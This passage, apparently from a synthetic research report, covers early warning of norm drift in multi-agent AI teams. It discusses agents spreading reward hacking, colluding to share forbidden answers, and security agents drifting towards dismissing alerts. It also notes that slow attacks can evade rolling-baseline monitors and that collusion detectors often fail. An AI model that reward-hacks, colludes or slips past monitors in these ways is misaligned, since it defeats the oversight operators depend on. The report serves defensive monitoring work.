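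The most direct test would be to give fresh copies of the research model the same broken task and the same news of a break-in, while varying how many colleagues appear to have joined. OpenAI has deactivated that model, and the investigators could not query it, but researchers can make similar comparisons with other models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* compares agents that see an accepted cheat with agents that see an empty record. It also compares agents told that the cheat was a teammate's work with agents told that it was their own earlier attempt, which separates the effect of a colleague's example from the effect of having any precedent.

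*More than Independent* recreates the wiki case as a quiz. Copies of one model each hold some of the answers in private notes and can write to a shared wiki, but their instructions forbid sharing answers. Varying the number of copies shows whether collusion becomes more common in larger groups. Even if the agents ignore one another, a larger group is more likely to contain at least one offender by chance. If each copy posts an answer unprompted 1% of the time, at least one will do so in 10% of groups of ten and 63% of groups of a hundred. Only a rise beyond that would be evidence that the agents influence one another.

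## Early warning signs in interaction data

Once most of a group has adopted a habit, the change is easy to see but may be hard to undo, so an operator would want a warning while most agents still follow the old norm. The best-known candidate for such a warning comes from the study of ecosystems and climate. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte et al., 2009) reviews evidence that many kinds of system show similar signals as they approach a tipping point.

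### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Near a tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. Let $x(t)$ be the gap between the security team's dismissal rate in round $t$ and its resting rate. A simple model is

$$x(t+1)=\lambda\,x(t)+\text{noise}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the gap that survives into the next round and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. At $\lambda=0.5$ a disturbance halves in one round, while at $\lambda=0.9$ this takes between six and seven. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, their variance $V$ is the same in every round, so $V=\lambda^2V+\sigma^2$ and

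$$V=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\lambda^2}$$

The variance is $1.33\sigma^2$ at $\lambda=0.5$ and $5.3\sigma^2$ at $\lambda=0.9$. The correlation between consecutive rounds is $\lambda$, so both the variance and the correlation rise as recovery slows.

If all agents decide once per round in response to the previous round, $\lambda$ is the slope of the group's response at its resting point. When the slope reaches 1, that point disappears and the variance formula goes to infinity. The table shows $\lambda$ approaching 1 for the 50 agents with $\beta=2$ and a slight lean towards escalation ($h=0.1$). These agents switch to dismissing once 15 committed dismissers have joined.

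| Committed dismissers | Dismissals by ordinary agents | $\lambda$ | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.11 | $1.01\sigma^2$ |
| 5 | 3% | 0.22 | $1.05\sigma^2$ |
| 10 | 7% | 0.43 | $1.22\sigma^2$ |
| 12 | 10% | 0.57 | $1.48\sigma^2$ |
| 14 | 17% | 0.87 | $4.2\sigma^2$ |

The warning from variance comes late. With 12 of the 15 dismissers in place, slowing has raised the variance by less than 50%, while a simple count would show that dismissals by ordinary agents had risen from 1% to 10%.

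The noise also changes with the dismissal rate. For $N$ agents that dismiss at a rate $p$, its variance is about $p(1-p)/N$, which grows more than tenfold as $p$ goes from 1% to 17%. The raw variance would therefore climb steeply even if recovery hadn't slowed, so an operator should first divide it by $p(1-p)/N$. Successive rounds can also be correlated even if no agent influences another, if some agents make no new decision in a round and the log repeats their last one.

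In ecology, the method has worked in at least one large experiment. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete, when the food web was already reorganising.

### When the warning fails

Slowing down gives a warning only if something gradually weakens the resting state. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) lists three kinds of change it would miss: a large shock from outside, a chance fluctuation that carries the system over the threshold, and an approach to the threshold too fast to leave a trend. All three are plausible for agents. Six compromised agents may join a team in the same round, a team of twelve may cross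 the threshold by chance, and an operator may change every agent's instructions overnight.

Even a gradual change can be hard to detect. Boettiger and Hastings fitted two models to each of three records, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They simulated each model 500 times and tested how well rising variance distinguished the two sets of simulations. They also tested a method that compares how well the two models fit the data. The table shows the share of systems approaching a tipping point that each method detected when it raised false alarms for 5% of stable systems.

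| Record | Data points | Rising variance | Model comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

For two of the three records, including the longest, rising variance was no more useful than random alarms, which would also catch 5% of the transitions. The test conditions were favorable, because the simulated transitions were exactly the kind the methods assume.

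Records from agent experiments are often even shorter. The standard error of an estimate of $\lambda$ from $n$ rounds is roughly $\sqrt{(1-\lambda^2)/n}$. With 15 rounds and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.22, so an operator could hardly tell a safe team from one in trouble. Reducing the error to 0.06 takes about 200 rounds, and $\lambda$ has to stay nearly constant throughout.

Studying only the teams that went wrong can make the method seem better than it is. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations in constant conditions and selected 266 that had collapsed purely by chance. Just before collapsing, these populations were more likely than the others to show rising variance and correlation, because a chance run towards the threshold produces both. An investigator who reads only the logs of captured teams could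 be misled in the same way. Operators of AI agents can address this by running many copies of a team and including the copies in which nothing happened, which most ecologists cannot do.

Averaging across behaviours can also hide slowing in one of them. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that stable behaviour in other dimensions of a system can mask the growth in variance and correlation. For example, a chart of all dismissals could hide a team's slow recovery on one kind of alert. An operator would have to track each kind separately, which would leave fewer decisions in each record.

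Evidence from social systems is thin and mostly discouraging. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) tested whether variance and correlation in small investors' trades could predict 163 reversals in how institutional trades affected prices. It found no significant warning and suggests that herding starts too suddenly for signals to build up. However, the reversals came about once every eight trading days and the indicators used 20-day windows, so a typical window covered two or three reversals instead of only the period before one. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a similar failure to predict the collapse of honey bee colonies.

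In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for slowing among GPT-4o agents in a simulated town. The agents worked in shared factories, could give to or attack one another, and died if they ran out of resources. The researchers altered the values in about half the agents' prompts. In runs that did not collapse, they measured how the town's population varied around its average.

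| Value removed from prompts | Correlation between successive days | Estimated distance from collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Benevolence | 0.993 | 5.4 |
| Power | 0.989 | 11.2 |
| Tradition | 0.958 | 21.4 |

The distance is the number of agents between the population's stable size and the size below which it collapses. Ranking the four towns by correlation gives the same order as ranking them by distance. The rise from 0.985 to 0.993 would roughly double the recovery time in the equation above. But Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of town and did not show that the correlation rose within one town before it collapsed. Their results also concern population size rather than norms.

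### What interaction records can add

An agent that dismisses one ambiguous alert has done nothing clearly wrong, so a monitor that checks each action separately can approve every step of a drift in norms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that when a fault lies in the interactions between agents, checks on individual agents can't reliably catch it. It adds that a company with a full view of its own agents may still miss a pattern that spans several companies. Interaction-level monitoring also tracks which agents influence which others and how behaviours spread.

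One useful measure is adoption after exposure, which is how much more often agents dismiss an alert after reading a colleague's dismissal. Measuring it requires a record of what each agent read and when, which a log of actions doesn't contain. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) found signs that one agent's effect on another depends only on the text currently in the prompt, so that text is especially worth recording.

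*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) shows how to use such records by comparing how far agents moved towards peers they had observed with how far they moved towards peers they hadn't. In the five games that reward imitation, agents moved towards observed peers, with a coefficient of 0.66 in Stag Hunt, a game whose best outcome requires everyone to cooperate. In a congestion game, which rewards avoiding the crowd, they moved away from observed peers. They moved away from unobserved peers even more strongly, because every agent received the same report on congestion. A shared news source can distort this measure in the same way in a real team.

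A falling rate of open disagreement may show that a norm is hardening. To measure it, an operator needs the agents' messages and, ideally, answers they gave in private. Without the private answers, the operator can't tell whether silent agents have no objections or are keeping their doubts to themselves, as many did on the July message board. The models' internal states may not give an earlier signal. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) found that when language models converse, internal signs of agreement appear later than written agreement.

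How quickly newcomers conform can indicate how strong a norm has become. The operator records how a new agent handles a set of alerts before it reads anything from the team, then counts the decisions it makes before it behaves like the other agents. If newcomers already share the team's habit when they arrive, there is no change to measure. The method also needs enough newcomers. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 60% dismissal rate among newcomers in one period from an 80% rate in another takes about 80 newcomers in each.

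Influence may also become concentrated in a few agents. An operator who can trace each decision to the message that prompted it can calculate the effective number of sources, which is one divided by the sum of the agents' squared shares of influence. Twelve equally influential agents count as 12 sources. If one agent accounts for half of all influence and the other eleven split the rest equally, the number falls to 3.7. A healthy team can also have a low number if a coordinator assigns everyone's work, and the measure can miss norms that drift through chance or mutual copying without any leader. Tracing is difficult when an agent has read dozens of entries before it acts.

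Planted test messages give the clearest evidence of influence between agents. An operator shows randomly chosen agents a message in which an invented colleague dismisses a norm, then compares their next decisions with those of the other agents. Because the choice is random, existing differences between agents can affect the result only through sampling error. But agents may recognise the test, and their responses may enter the shared log and start the drift that the operator hoped to detect.

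Running the test on a copy of the team avoids that second problem. The operator can also measure recovery directly by pushing the copy's dismissal rate up by 20 percentage points and watching it return. After two rounds, 5 of those points would remain at $\lambda=0.5$ and 16 at $\lambda=0.9$, so a few repeated pushes could reveal a slowdown that would take hundreds of ordinary rounds to detect.

All these measures work only if whatever spreads is visible in the agents' text. *Xeno-Interpretability* argues that models may use distinctions that humans have no concept for, and that these could spread between agents while being only partly visible in their messages. Nobody has shown a norm spreading this way.

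### Influence or a shared preference

Suppose one agent dismisses an alert, and a second agent that reads its log dismisses a similar alert an hour later. The second agent may have copied the first, or both may already have been inclined to dismiss such alerts. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved that observation alone generally can't separate these explanations when hidden traits affect both people's behaviour and whom they are connected to.

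The first agent's dismissal is evidence about its hidden traits, such as a line in its prompt that stresses speed. If agents with similar prompts tend to read the same log, its traits are evidence about its colleague's traits, which predict what the colleague will do. The first agent's behaviour therefore predicts the colleague's later behaviour even if the colleague never copies anyone. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help distinguish copying from similar traits, and neither does accounting for the colleague's past behaviour.

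The opposite error is also possible. Shalizi and Thomas show that imitation alone can make behaviour look as if people's traits caused it. If a habit of dismissing happens to spread among the agents that guard payroll data, an analyst may blame their prompt, although the habit could just as easily have spread among the agents that guard test servers.

Separating the two requires a record of either the traits that shape behaviour or the traits that determine who is connected to whom. Operators of AI agents are much better placed to do this than sociologists because they know each agent's model, prompt and tools, and can assign agents to logs at random. They lose part of this advantage when agents choose what to read, as the agents did on the message board.

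Yang approached the problem by experiment, varying a neighbour's opinion and measuring slopes that Yang calls coupling gains. A shared preference can't produce these slopes, because the model has the same preference in every condition. But the slopes aren't specifically social, since they changed little when Yang replaced the neighbour with an impersonal number (from 0.47 to 0.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 0.11 to 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.8). Agents may likewise follow a log because they take it as evidence about the alerts, rather than to fit in.

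Yang also proposed a test for whole groups. Suppose an agent's new opinion combines its neighbours' average, with weight $\gamma$, the answer $p$ that the model prefers anyway, with weight $\eta$, and the agent's starting opinion, with the remaining weight. If the group starts with an average of $m_0$, its final average is

$$m^*=(1-\kappa)\,m_0+\kappa\,p,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

A tester starts groups at different values of $m_0$ and checks whether the final average tracks $m_0$. If it does, $\kappa$ is near 0 and the agents have averaged one another's opinions. If every group ends at $p$, $\kappa$ is near 1 and the model's own preference has determined the outcome. Mutual influence increases the effect of this preference. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the preference has a weight of only a tenth in each update but determines half of the final average.

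Yang ran this test with four models. On four debatable subjects, including remote work and nuclear power, the groups ended within two points of their starting average on a 0 to 100 scale. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended 46 points lower than they started and the DeepSeek groups 18 points lower, while the Gemini groups did not change. Agreement among Claude agents that the Earth is not flat is therefore weak evidence of their influence on one another.

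However, a group that always ends in the same place isn't necessarily following a shared preference. Magistrali and Shani's security teams returned to roughly their old dismissal rate after an attack, but that rate depended on interaction, since it was about twice an isolated agent's. So an operator should also compare the group's final behaviour with the isolated agent's answer. Yang's groups had only six to ten agents and ran for a few rounds, so it is unclear how well the test works for teams that run for weeks.

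### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms if drift is rare. Suppose an operator watches 1,000 populations, of which 1% are drifting. The monitor detects 90% of drifting populations and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. It will correctly flag 9 of the 10 drifting populations and wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 healthy ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

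$$\frac{0.9\times10}{0.9\times10+0.05\times990}=\frac{9}{58.5}\approx15\%$$

The figure falls to 5% with the 25% detection rate that rising variance achieved in Boettiger and Hastings's simulated population. Repeated checks add false alarms. If each weekly check of a healthy population has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of healthy populations will have at least one within ten weeks.

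Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last drifting population. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 65% of alarms would be right. A second test can have a similar effect. Suppose the operator follows each alarm by planting messages in a copy of the team, and this test has the same error rates as the monitor but errs independently. Then 77% of the populations flagged by both would really be drifting, but about two of the ten drifting populations would be missed instead of one. Even an alarm that is right 15% of the time is a good reason to run a second test that takes little effort, though not to shut a team down.

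### Tests on agent logs

Of the monitors tested in 2026, the closest to a norm monitor is the one Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) describe in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulated five GPT-4o-mini agents that learned answers from one another. Of 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and 10 had answers that changed over time. In each round, the monitor put the same questions to every agent, reduced the answers to a single number for the whole group, and raised an alarm when that number moved too far from its earlier average.

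When the monitor used a fixed baseline from rounds 100 to 300, it soon raised repeated false alarms because the agents were correctly learning new answers. A rolling baseline of the latest 200 rounds solved that problem but made gradual attacks harder to detect. Starting at round 400, one agent gave a planted answer increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. The monitor clearly detected the change when the agent reached that rate in 10 rounds, but largely missed it when the increase took 800 rounds, because the baseline moved along with the group. The slower attack also did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy.

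Norm drift is often slow, so this weakness matters. Even a sudden change becomes part of a rolling baseline after 200 rounds. Helm and colleagues proved that a slow enough attack can evade rolling baselines under certain assumptions, and they conjecture that the same trade-off between tolerating learning and catching slow attacks applies to every monitor. An operator may be able to reduce this trade-off by using a fixed baseline for alerts whose right answer can't change and a rolling one for the rest. Helm and colleagues estimated detection rates from 100 simulations of each kind, with a simple program in place of the language model. Their method also fitted all rounds together, including later ones, so it would need changes before it could give live warnings.

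Rath proposes an index with 12 components, such as consistency of answers, choice of tools and agreement between agents. In Rath's simulations, the index detected drift after a median of 73 interactions. No real agents took part, so that number reflects the simulations' assumptions. The index also counts frequent agreement as a sign of stability, so a team that converged on dismissing every alert would improve its score on that component.

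Collusion is a harder test because the agents have something to hide. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) trained five detectors on the internal activity of models told to collude, then tested them on agents that colluded without being told to. Three of the five did no better than chance. Only two of the 229 episodes with collusion contained reasoning that openly mentioned it, so reading the agents' reasoning would have missed nearly all of them. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) offers a stricter benchmark that includes innocent agents that resemble colluders. It scores monitors after the fourth round of discussion, before any vote, so they must at least detect collusion before the outcome.

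Most other monitors look for failed tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems and found that faults usually entered early. Agents detected a problem in a third of the runs but never removed its effects. Important findings can also get lost among trivial ones. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), monitors produced 10,453 findings. Only 97 came from comparisons between runs, and 23 of those belonged to the more serious class. Those 23 would have been hard to find if the system hadn't sorted findings by type.

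A high score doesn't always mean that a monitor can recognize what went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows that failed runs tend to be longer and that human labellers usually name the last step as the decisive one. A rule that always picks the last step, regardless of the log's content, was right 67% to 96% of the time. A norm monitor could also score well simply because teams with bad norms had longer logs.

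*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) comes closest to measuring how early warnings appear. In failed runs that triggered a warning, agents produced an average of 47% to 64% of their text after the first warning, depending on task difficulty, so an operator could have stopped these runs about halfway through. These averages exclude failures that came without a warning.

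None of these tests measures lead time, which is how early a monitor would warn that a population's norm is about to change. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) shows what such a test could look like, using training runs of language models. A monitor saw a short stretch of each run that ended before failure. When the stretch ended 2% of the run's length before failure, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a failing run above a healthy one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it ended 10% before, the figure fell to 67%.

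To test a monitor for norm change, a researcher could make many copies of one team of agents, push some slowly towards a tipping point and leave the others alone. The monitor would receive data only from past rounds. The researcher would record how long before each change it raised an alarm, and how often it raised one in copies that never changed. The test should include some copies that tip suddenly or by chance, because critical slowing down gives no useful warning of such changes, while a monitor that tracks interactions might.
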